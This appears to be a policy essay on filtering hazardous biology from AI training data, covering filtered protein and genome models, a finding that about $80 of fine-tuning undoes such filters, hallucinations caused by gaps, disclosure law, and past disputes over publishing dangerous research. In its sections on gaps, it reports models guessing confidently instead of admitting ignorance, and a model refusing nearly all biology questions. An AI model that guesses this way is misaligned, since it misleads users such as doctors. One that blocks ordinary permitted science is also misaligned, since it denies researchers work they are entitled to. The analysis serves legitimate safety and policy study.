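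O'Brien also suggested giving the public the filtered model and giving registered users, such as biologists, a copy trained further on the removed material. He thought the public version might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, and that this would be enough for more than 99% of users. That may well be right, but the remaining users, who would lose the most, are the working scientists on whose behalf critics object. They would need the company's approval to use the copy with the removed material.

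### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open leave out

Biological foundation models give clearer evidence about losses of specialist ability. Databases label each sequence by organism, so researchers can test a model on exactly the group they removed from its training data.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe excluding every virus that infects eukaryotes from the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi, so the exclusion covers viruses of tomatoes and honeybees as well as viruses of people. The team kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Its stated aim was to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease, and Brian Hie, one of the scientists behind the Evo models, told The New York Times (2026), "We just wanted to be extra careful."

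Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its estimates of how mutations would affect the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the researchers tried to get it to complete a human viral protein, the results were close to random. But its estimates of mutation effects on bacterial and human proteins were competitive with those of the best models of its kind.

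Brixi and colleagues took these failures as a sign that the exclusion had worked, but warned that further training might get around it. The exclusion probably did weaken Evo 2's performance on viruses, but the tests can't show by how much, because nobody trained an otherwise identical model with the viruses left in. Models of this kind often perform poorly on viruses even when their training data includes them.

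Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, looked at why. They grouped similar proteins in the database behind the ESM family of models and found 119 groups from cellular organisms for every group from viruses. They also measured perplexity, roughly the number of amino acids a model is choosing between when it fills in a gap. A model guessing at random among the 20 standard amino acids would score 20. One ESM model that had trained on viruses had a median score of 3.2 on cellular proteins and 15.3 on viral ones.

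A shortage of viral data is only part of the explanation. The same model scored 5.3 on cellular proteins added to the database after its release, so it could handle unfamiliar non-viral proteins reasonably well. Bigot and colleagues think viral proteins also follow different evolutionary rules, since viruses mutate fast and pack several functions into small genomes.

ESM3-open allows a better comparison than Evo 2 does. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of closely regulated pathogens and toxins. They also removed potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes protein function. The other ESM3 models that Bigot and colleagues tested, including one of the same size, were all trained on data that included viral sequences. According to Maiwald and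 colleagues, the ESM3 team found that the exclusion substantially weakened the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins but did little harm elsewhere.

Legitimate researchers use the abilities these exclusions remove. Bigot and colleagues list several studies in which virologists used protein models to work out the function of viral proteins unlike any known ones, predict which bacteria a bacteriophage will infect, or estimate which hosts a virus can reach. Scientists have continued this work even though the models have difficulty predicting viral proteins, because they still capture useful patterns in them.

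Some virologists have built their own models instead. *Protein Set Transformer* describes one trained on viral genomes. Its developers judged the risks to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That is reassuring about safety, but it also means the model does little to fill the gap for someone who studies human viruses.

Research on bacteriophages has fared much better. In August 2026, The New York Times reported that scientists at Arc Institute had trained Evo further on one family of bacteriophages and used it to design new viral genomes. They made DNA for 285 of them, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than the natural virus they were based on. So a filter that sorts sequences by host can leave a neighbouring field almost unaffected, which no text filter has yet been shown to do.

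### Protein models trained with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, a team that included researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, ran the comparison that was missing for Evo 2. They trained copies of the protein model ESM-2 from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one copy on all the data and others on data without some or all viral proteins. They then tested every model on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations by how well the protein would still work, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

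Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left them about as good on everything else. The loss was greater in larger models. The researchers compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory results, scoring agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The score did not fall significantly in the three smallest models, but it fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

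The loss grew because the unfiltered models improved faster. This table gives the gain in the same score between the smallest and largest model, with and without viruses in the training data.

| | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Gain on other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained only 36% of the benefit of larger size on viral proteins, but nearly all of it on other proteins. If the pattern continues, virologists will fall further behind their colleagues with each generation of filtered models, and tests on small models will understate what they lose. The gap was still widening when the researchers stopped training, which they did earlier than the original ESM-2 team, so a fully trained model would probably show a larger loss.

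The loss was uneven across viruses in a way that is awkward for both sides. Most of it fell on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the mutation task, the researchers could be confident of a loss only for this family. Performance on the family that includes influenza hardly changed. This seems to be because the unfiltered models were good at retroviruses and bad at influenza, so they had little ability to lose on influenza. Among human viruses, the largest losses were on those the researchers had not classed as pathogens of concern.

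For a critic, this means the filter did the most damage where the model had been most useful to medicine, which had little to do with where the danger was greatest. A defender can answer that a model that was never good at influenza posed little risk there, and that the filter will matter more as models improve. Bigot and colleagues found some support for that expectation. The share of human viral proteins that an ESM model could predict well rose from about 5% at 300 million parameters to about 17% at 6 billion, but the influenza family was among those that stayed difficult.

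The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They trained each model only once and used a single design, which is weaker on viral proteins than some of its rivals. Their tests also measure skill with viral proteins, which is very different from the ability to cause harm, and there is no accepted way to estimate the second from the first. This makes the benefits of filtering less certain than its drawbacks, because the tests directly measure the ability a virologist would lose when ranking mutations but not how much the public's risk would fall.

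### Whether a filter that is cheap to undo is worth its cost

About $80 of further training restored even the largest filtered protein model to the level of its unfiltered counterpart at filling in amino acids and ranking mutations. The restored models became very slightly worse at other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering can suppress an ability selectively but isn't a robust safeguard by itself. They regarded the finding as a possible information hazard (true information that creates a risk when it spreads) and withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code.

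The low price supports the objection that filtering is disproportionate, meaning that it achieves too little to justify the burden it imposes. Everyone who downloads a filtered model gets the weaker version. Someone determined to misuse it can pay to restore the missing ability, and one person doing so is enough for copies to start circulating. A virologist who wanted to check a few mutations may not have a colleague who can retrain a model, and may decide it isn't worth the trouble. The filter could then burden honest researchers more than the people it is meant to stop.

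If a misuser can undo the filter for $80, so can a university virology laboratory, so the filter places little burden on well-equipped groups that already work with such models. But this reply also concedes half of the objection, because a filter that is so cheap to remove can't be much of an obstacle to anyone with the same equipment.

Defenders make a stronger case when they argue that computing was never the main barrier. The $80 doesn't buy the right data or the skill to use it, and someone with a vague wish to cause harm may lack both. A safeguard can be worth having even if it stops only less capable people.

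How well this works depends on the kind of model. For text models, obtaining the data is a real barrier, as the cost of assembling WMDP suggests. The barrier is weak for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public, which is why Maiwald and colleagues thought it reasonable to leave out the cost of obtaining them. Some scientists have proposed a system of biosecurity data levels that would raise the barrier by restricting access to the most sensitive data. The Maiwald study gives this proposal some support, because its models didn't easily learn about one family of viruses from data on others.

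The skill barrier has a different weakness. It blocks people according to their training, regardless of their intentions, so it would stop a hospital doctor as surely as an amateur poisoner. For protein models in particular, it may also stop few of the people who could cause harm. Doing anything with the scores and sequences these models produce requires considerable knowledge of biology and access to a laboratory. Many people who could use that output to cause harm could probably also retrain the model, or find someone who could.

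Unlike a specialized biological model, a chatbot can explain things to a beginner, so a filter that withholds that help might prevent some harm even if an expert could undo it. The proportionality objection therefore seems stronger against filters on specialized biological models, where the public evidence of lost ability is also clearest, than against filters on open-weight language models. The balance could shift again for the largest models of either kind. Undoing the filter took more resources for larger protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Honest researchers would then need those extra resources too.

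A developer can also reduce the burden by filtering less. In the protein study, the narrowest filter used in training removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%. In the 650-million-parameter models, the narrow filter produced nearly two thirds of the broad filter's average loss on viral proteins, and the damage stayed mostly within the families it removed. Wei, by contrast, reported that narrow filters did little when applied to text. The difference may arise because a language model can infer a missing topic from related writing more easily than a protein model can infer one virus from another.

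Given these figures, the stated aim of keeping Evo 2 from designing human viruses does not easily justify such a broad exclusion. Leaving out the viruses of other mammals is defensible, since those are the most likely to spread to people. Leaving out plant viruses is harder to defend. It would need a different reason, such as the danger of an attack on crops, and it removes data that plant scientists need to protect crops from viruses.

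## Gaps that users are not told about

Evo 2's developers published that they left plant viruses out of its training data, so a plant scientist can learn of the gap before using the model. People who use a filtered chatbot rarely get such notice. They may encounter a gap only when they ask about a topic that was removed, and even then they may not recognize it.

### A doctor's question

Suppose a doctor is treating a kidney transplant patient for cytomegalovirus, a common virus that becomes dangerous when the immune system is weak. The usual drug, ganciclovir, has stopped working. The laboratory reports a mutation in the viral gene UL97, and the doctor asks a chatbot whether the mutation explains the failure and what to prescribe instead.

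Part of the answer is in the textbooks. Ganciclovir works only after an enzyme made by UL97 activates it, so mutations in that gene can cause resistance. Foscarnet doesn't need the enzyme and usually still works, but it can damage the kidneys, which is a serious drawback for this patient. Some UL97 mutations cause only weak resistance, and the doctor may then be able to raise the dose of ganciclovir instead. A model might have to learn which mutations those are from a handful of specialist papers. Suppose a filter deleted those papers, since drug resistance in viruses is a standard example of a dual-use subject. The case is hypothetical, but the model could respond in any of these ways:

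- It admits that it has no information about this mutation.
- It invents an answer, perhaps with a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.
- It extrapolates from better-known UL97 mutations and recommends foscarnet. This is a sensible guess, but if the mutation is one of the weak ones, the patient risks kidney damage unnecessarily.
- It searches the web, finds the papers and answers from them.

The doctor can't easily tell an invented or extrapolated answer from a well-founded one, because they may all sound equally confident. Even a true answer can mislead the doctor, who may take "I know of no reports linking this mutation to resistance" to mean that no such reports exist.

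### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, asked a leading open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors partly to pretraining. A model learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like, but it has no pattern from which to infer a date missing from its training data.

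They make this precise by comparing writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

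where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible but false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays missing from the training data, the model can only judge at random, so it is wrong about half the time. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, which makes V/E tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100%.

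A related result covers facts that are rare in the training data but not absent. After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appears exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

A filter makes more facts rare. Suppose it deletes 90% of the papers on a subject, choosing each one independently. About 97% of the facts that used to appear in three papers will now appear in one paper or none, compared with about 3% of the facts that used to appear in 50. A filtered model could therefore explain correctly how ganciclovir works and then guess about the mutation, and the correct explanation would make the guess more believable.

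Developers can train a model to admit ignorance after pretraining, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. On one factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini by answering nearly every question, although over three quarters of its answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If declining earned 75% of the credit, for example, a model would do best to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that hallucinations aren't inevitable, since a model can decline when it is unsure.

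### Whether models can recognize their own gaps

Models often have some internal sign that an answer is doubtful. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) estimated this doubt from the probabilities that small models assigned to the words of their own answers. The estimate ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then used it to train the models to decline doubtful questions, which reduced false answers.

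Without such training, a model may not act on the signal. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detected internally that a problem had no solution but still failed to say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer, and that training for reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average.

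Some newer models do much better. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, with instructions to answer only when confident. A model's hallucination rate is the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partly correctly or not at all. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, guesses far more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right.

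Such differences seem to come largely from choices made after pretraining. When *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on facts beyond their knowledge, wrong answers rather than refusals made up 98–99% of the failures for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its mini version, but only 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models. Of two equally filtered models, one could therefore give the doctor a wrong answer where the other would refuse.

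The evidence on OpenAI's filtered gpt-oss models is mixed. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the smaller model declined to answer 56% of general-knowledge questions, but Jackson and colleagues found that the larger one hallucinated so much that they considered it unsuitable for work that depends on factual accuracy. Neither test isolates the subjects OpenAI filtered.

Even a model that reliably answers "I don't know" can't explain why. It may never have seen the fact, or it may have learned the fact and declined to give it out of caution. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests that such caution is why some newer models appear to know less than older ones. A wrong answer doesn't show that the fact was missing from training either, because models sometimes fail to express knowledge they have, as *CalibraRL* (2026) notes. Pretraining on a filtered corpus doesn't teach a model that anything is missing,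 so the model can't tell users about the gap unless the developer adds that information later.

### How a refusal differs

When a model refuses, the doctor at least knows to look elsewhere. She can rephrase the question, try another model, complain to the company or apply for fuller access. Outsiders can also count refusals. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 93% to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of passing those questions to a weaker model. Anthropic later removed most of its biology blocks because they stopped too many harmless requests. This kind of mistake is much easier to find when each block leaves a record.

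Refusals can also be hard to notice. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered questions that the safeguards had flagged. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded such switches in about 8% of its tasks, mostly on science questions. A user who didn't know about the switch would be much like the doctor with the filtered model.

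Anthropic could tell users about these gaps by putting a notice in the answer, but a training-data filter acts months before a user asks a question, so nothing happens during the conversation for a notice to report. To find out which answers the filter changed, the developer would have to train a second model without it and compare the two.

### What developers have disclosed

The gpt-oss model card describes OpenAI's filtering in one sentence. Readers can't tell from it which parts of biology the filters covered, how much they removed or how often they were wrong.

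In the same card, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches its o3 model on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, and suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost limit the alternatives. It warns that the models do not replace a medical professional, but the health section doesn't mention the filter. A hospital that runs the model offline to protect patient records would have good reason to want to know about the filter.

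Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reduced several biology datasets by a factor of about two. They don't name the datasets there or say whether OpenAI dropped half of the documents or trained on each of them less often. The difference matters to specialists. If OpenAI dropped half at random, a fact found in one document had an even chance of disappearing, while a fact found in ten had a chance of about one in a thousand.

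The loss may have been small. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss scored similarly to o4-mini, which had trained without this reduction, on both biology and general tests. That is reassuring for users, but it also suggests that the reduction did little for safety. The comparison is weak evidence for either conclusion because the two models differ in other ways too.

The EleutherAI team disclosed far more, including its filtering code, the share of documents removed and a few samples. It still withheld the full set of removed documents "in an abundance of caution", according to *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* also criticizes AI companies that had mentioned filtering, because none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how much.

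Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, told Fortune she was annoyed by what she called a favourite story of OpenAI's, that its training data is too vast for anyone to know what is in it. She hoped the project would help show that this is wrong. The excuse is especially weak for filtering, because a company that filters its corpus has already run a program over the documents and could use the same program to count what it removed from each field.

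### The argument from epistemic autonomy

The complaint about secrecy has a moral side as well as a practical one. Critics can put it as an argument about epistemic autonomy:

1. To form beliefs by their own inquiry, people must be able to judge how far to rely on a source for a particular question.
2. They can't judge this without knowing roughly which subjects the source leaves out.
3. Users of a model with undisclosed filtering don't know this, and they usually can't work it out from the model's answers.
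4. Telling them would cost the developer little and would not create a serious danger.
5. A developer should not impair people's ability to judge their sources when it could easily avoid doing so.

The argument implies that developers who filter should disclose the gaps. It doesn't show that filtering itself is wrong, since a company could accept every premise, publish a good description of its filter and keep filtering.

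The first premise doesn't require people to check everything for themselves. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, in *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), argues that it is often rational to take an expert's word, provided one has grounds for thinking the expert is better placed to know. The doctor can rely on the model without reading every paper on cytomegalovirus, but she needs some reason to think it is well placed to answer this question. Its good answers on the rest of medicine give her a misleading reason to think so.

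Sanford Goldberg's essay *If That Were True I Would Have Heard About It by Now* (2011) supports the second premise. Goldberg points out that people learn from what their sources don't report. Someone who follows the news may reasonably believe that no head of state died yesterday, because the news would have covered it. This reasoning works only if the source would have reported the event. A doctor reasons the same way when she takes a model's silence about a mutation as a sign that nobody has linked it to resistance, but a filter has removed the coverage that her reasoning depends on.

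C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), describes an epistemic bubble as a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, possibly without anyone intending it. People inside one may become overconfident because they hear no disagreement. Nguyen writes about communities, so the comparison with a filtered model is loose, but it explains why a developer's good motives don't settle the matter. The doctor is equally misinformed whether the developer meant to stop a bioweapon or to hide something embarrassing.

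Joshua Hatherley argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) that people can rely on an AI system but can't properly trust it, because trust applies only to agents who can be held responsible. If he is right, the developer has the duty to be candid about gaps, even if the model never states anything false.

The third and fourth premises are the easiest to attack, because users already know that chatbots make mistakes and many products carry a warning to check important answers. But the warning applies equally to every answer, so the doctor can't learn from it that questions about viruses need more checking than questions about blood pressure.

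### Replies in defence of silence

One reply is that every training corpus is curated. Developers remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages, and they rarely publish a list of what they removed. Books and newspapers leave things out too. On this view, a hazard filter adds one more omission to the many that people don't complain about.

That is a fair point about disclosure in general, but users can anticipate some gaps. Most people would expect a model to be weak on a village's local history or a paper published last week, because little text about them was available for training. A hazard filter can remove subjects on which scientists have written thousands of papers, and a user who knows the field has good reason to expect a model to be good at those. The case for a specific warning is strongest where the gap would surprise an informed user.

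A better reply is that a filtered model can still search for papers and use the ones it finds. If the doctor's model searches for the mutation and finds the right paper, the gap does her no harm. The objection is therefore much weaker for chatbots that search routinely.

Search works less well when the model has had little training on the subject, because it may guess confidently instead of looking something up. Jackson and colleagues add that a model must understand a question's context and acronyms to search efficiently. A model trained on very little text about "UL97" may choose poor search terms or miss that a result concerns a different mutation. The hospital that keeps its model offline can't use web search, though it could supply its own collection of papers.

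The most serious reply is that a list of omissions could help someone who wants to cause harm, because a complete list of deleted documents would show them which ones a filter had flagged as dangerous. If nearly all the deletions are mistakes, the list would mostly contain harmless pages on subjects such as basketball and ordinary medicine. A more precise filter would produce a more dangerous list, so the developers with the most precise filters have the strongest reason to keep their lists private.

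This reply is much weaker against disclosure by topic. *Deep Ignorance* names the six areas that its hazard test covers, including dual-use virology, reverse genetics and research on viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). A would-be attacker learns almost nothing from these names, since governments and scientists have discussed the dangers of such work in public for years. Evo 2's published exclusion is just as harmless, because a virologist can read about it and choose another tool without learning anything about how to make a virus more dangerous.

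A topic name may still be too vague to help the doctor. OpenAI's phrase for its main target, "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", would be unlikely to make her think of a transplant patient. A topic name also covers only what the developer meant to remove, while many of the losses are mistakes, such as the hepatitis B paper that EleutherAI's filter deleted. Developers could address both problems by publishing the approximate share of documents removed from each medical and scientific field, along with test scores for those fields. That would warn her about virology in general, though not about this mutation, without identifying any document.

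The model could also give the warning itself. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines a question tells the user how to find reliable information. A developer could train a filtered model to say, when it declines, that its training data left out some specialist virology, and to suggest a medical database. This would work only when the model detected that a question fell in the gap, so it could supplement published figures but not replace them.

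### What the law requires developers to say

Neither of the two best-known laws on training-data transparency requires a developer to name the scientific subjects it removed.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers use a template, issued by the European Commission in July 2025, to describe the size and type of their data and its main sources, including the web domains from which they collected the most. A shorter part on data processing covers how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. A virology paper is legal, so a developer that deletes one doesn't have to report it there, although it may do so voluntarily. The public may therefore learn little from these summaries about which scientific material was removed. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, refers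 to safety filtering without naming a hazardous subject.

The Act requires more detail in documents that the public doesn't see. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators that covers how they curated their data, including filtering, and must help companies that build products on a model understand its limitations. But developers are exempt from both duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption covers many of the open-weight models for which developers have the best reason to filter training data, although they must still publish the summary.

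California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is more relevant. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data and for what purpose. On a natural reading, a developer that removed hazardous biology has to disclose that it filtered the data for safety. It doesn't have to disclose which subjects it removed, how much it removed or how this affected the model's answers. A sentence like the one in the gpt-oss model card would probably be enough to comply.

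## How earlier disputes over publishing dangerous research were decided

In earlier disputes over dangerous research, authors nearly always knew that somebody objected to their work and could usually argue back. A scientist won't be told if a filter deletes her paper, and neither transparency law gives her a way to find out. Supporters of filtering cite the earlier disputes as evidence that scientists have long accepted some limits on dangerous information, while critics cite them to show how much argument it used to take to impose a limit.

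### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, nearly all serious American research on codes was secret. Much of it was done at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and intercepts those of other countries. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which explained how two people who have never met can agree on a secret key even if someone is listening to every message. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical code based on similar ideas. They offered to mail their report to any reader of Scientific American who sent a stamped envelope.

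The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society, and warned that presenting cryptography papers at a conference it was sponsoring could violate the rules on exporting weapons. The agency said he had acted on his own. The IEEE left the decision to the authors. MIT held back the RSA report for several months while its lawyers considered the risk. Stanford's lawyer thought that Hellman's two students faced more legal risk than Hellman did, so he presented their papers while they stood beside him, and none of them was prosecuted.

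In 1978 the government used a stronger power. At the NSA's request, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he wanted to patent. He could have gone to prison for discussing it. His university protested, newspapers took up the case, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

Funding was another source of pressure. In 1980 Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant and learned that the NSA wanted to pay for part of it. He refused because he feared the agency would then have a say in what he published. The foundation eventually funded the work itself.

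The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a compromise, and a study group of scientists, university representatives and an NSA official proposed one in 1981. Authors would voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. If an author disputed the changes the NSA asked for, an advisory committee would consider the case, but the author could publish regardless of its opinion. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented, arguing that open research made everyone's codes stronger and that the government had not shown a need for restraints. Some researchers sent in papers, the NSA rarely asked for changes, and the arrangement gradually fell out of use.

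RSA and related methods went on to protect online banking and shopping. The NSA's worry was reasonable, since strong codes also protect foreign governments and criminals, but secrecy would probably not have kept the ideas from them for long. In 1997 the British government revealed that its own cryptographers had found the same basic methods in the early 1970s and kept them secret, which had not stopped Diffie and the others from finding them independently.

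Judges played little part in these disputes, but American courts dealt with related questions in 1979, when the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, and in the 1990s, when programmers challenged export controls on encryption code.

### Mousepox and the first review board

Biologists had no equivalent of the NSA's scheme when Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra accidentally made mousepox more deadly. They were altering the virus, which does not infect people, in the hope of making mice infertile, because plagues of mice ruin Australian crops. The altered virus killed mice that should have survived it, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the obvious fear was that someone would try to alter smallpox in a similar way.

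The scientists and their institutions decided whether to publish, after discussing the danger among themselves and with government officials. They published in the Journal of Virology in 2001, partly to warn other researchers that such an accident was possible. Critics thought the paper also alerted people who might misuse the result. Other laboratories went on to test which drugs and vaccines still protected animals against viruses altered in this way, which they could hardly have done if the result had not been published.

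The mousepox paper changed procedures more than access to information. In 2003 the editors of Science, Nature and other leading journals announced that they might ask for changes to a paper, or refuse it, if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. A committee of the US National Academies used mousepox as one of its examples in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) and called for a national board to advise on such cases. The government set one up, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, with up to 25 voting members, including biologists and specialists in law and security. The board could recommend that a journal leave something out, but it could not enforce the recommendation.

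### The 1918 influenza virus

The board reviewed its first publication case in 2005, within months of its first meeting. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several other institutions had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. They wanted to know why it had been so deadly. The journal Science had already accepted their paper when senior health officials asked the board for an urgent opinion. The board voted unanimously for publication, and the authors added a passage on the safety precautions and the work's value for public health.

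Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science, wrote afterwards that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it, unless the government had classified it. The board's influence therefore depended on whether editors chose to follow its advice. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy thought the editor and the board were both wrong. In *Recipe for Destruction* (2005), a New York Times essay, they called publishing the virus's genome "extremely foolish" and compared it to publishing the design of a weapon.

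Researchers have since used the reconstructed virus to study what makes influenza severe and whether modern vaccines and drugs work against it. Nobody is known to have misused the paper. That record is only mildly reassuring, because a disaster with a one in a thousand chance each year would most likely not have happened in two decades.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Both sides of the filtering debate can draw the most support from the next case, because the board reversed its own decision. Two teams with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, in which influenza behaves much as it does in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever passed from one person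 to another. Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

In the autumn of 2011, the government asked the board to read both manuscripts. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed this on to the authors and journals as a request. The editors took it seriously but wanted the government to set up a way for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details.

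Sharing the omitted details only with selected scientists turned out to be the hard part. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, prevent leaks, and comply with export controls and freedom of information law. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together influenza researchers, journal editors and health officials in Geneva. They concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would do more good than publishing them with details removed. Critics complained that influenza researchers had dominated the meeting.

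The board met again at the end of March. This time Fouchier and Kawaoka came in person, with revised manuscripts and new data. The members also heard a classified briefing. Fouchier explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than press reports had suggested. Other scientists argued that the details would help health agencies recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. All 18 members who voted supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against it, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result, with too many speakers who had a stake in the research.

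The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one, and Science published the paper in June. His university went to court over whether the government could demand a licence. The university lost in 2013, and an appeal court later set the judgment aside without settling the question.

Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they did not resume until January 2013, a month before the US government released new rules for work on such pathogens.

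A critic of filtering can point out that the same experts reversed their conclusions on the same two experiments within four months, partly because they heard from the researchers. A defender can answer that a third of the voting members still opposed full publication of one paper, so the worry was not foolish. The first recommendation also failed partly because nobody could give the details to some readers and withhold them from others. The developer of an open-weight model has the same problem, but a company that keeps its weights private can choose which users get the details.

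In 2013 scientists at California's health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Government laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin did work, so the sequence became public. While it was secret, other scientists had trouble checking whether the toxin was a new type, and it turned out to be a hybrid of known types.

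### Horsepox

David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a virus that most experts thought was extinct in nature. An American company paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Because the money was private and the laboratory was in Canada, the American rules on federally funded research did not apply.

Two journals rejected David Evans's paper on synthesizing horsepox virus. PLOS ONE published it in January 2018 after its committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Biosecurity specialists such as Gregory Koblentz and Tom Inglesby objected strongly, arguing that the work could help someone recreate the closely related smallpox virus and that the world didn't badly need another smallpox vaccine. Evans replied that experts had long known recreating smallpox was possible and that governments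 should start planning for it.

Evans had already told a World Health Organization committee about the result in 2016, and journalists had reported it in 2017, so a refusal by PLOS ONE would have withheld only the details. The case also shows that one journal's refusal does little to prevent publication when an author can submit to another.

Most papers never get even this much attention, and the famous cases are known partly because somebody noticed them. Sharma and colleagues describe journals' checks for dual-use research as weak and checks for preprints as weaker still, since authors can post a preprint before journal reviewers see it. Some journals tried asking authors to report dual-use oversight in a free-text box, which relied on authors to recognize the problem. Fewer than 25 countries have a formal system for overseeing such research.

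### How computer security handles dangerous findings

Security researchers face the same problem so often that they have developed customs for it. In the 1990s many of them published software flaws immediately, because companies tended to ignore private reports. The companies complained that this helped criminals. The usual compromise, coordinated disclosure, is to tell the software's maker first and publish after a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a deadline of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

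A deadline for publishing a software flaw gives the maker time to write a fix and a reason to hurry. It also limits how long the flaw stays secret. Once most users have installed the fix, publication does little harm, and other researchers can learn from the mistake.

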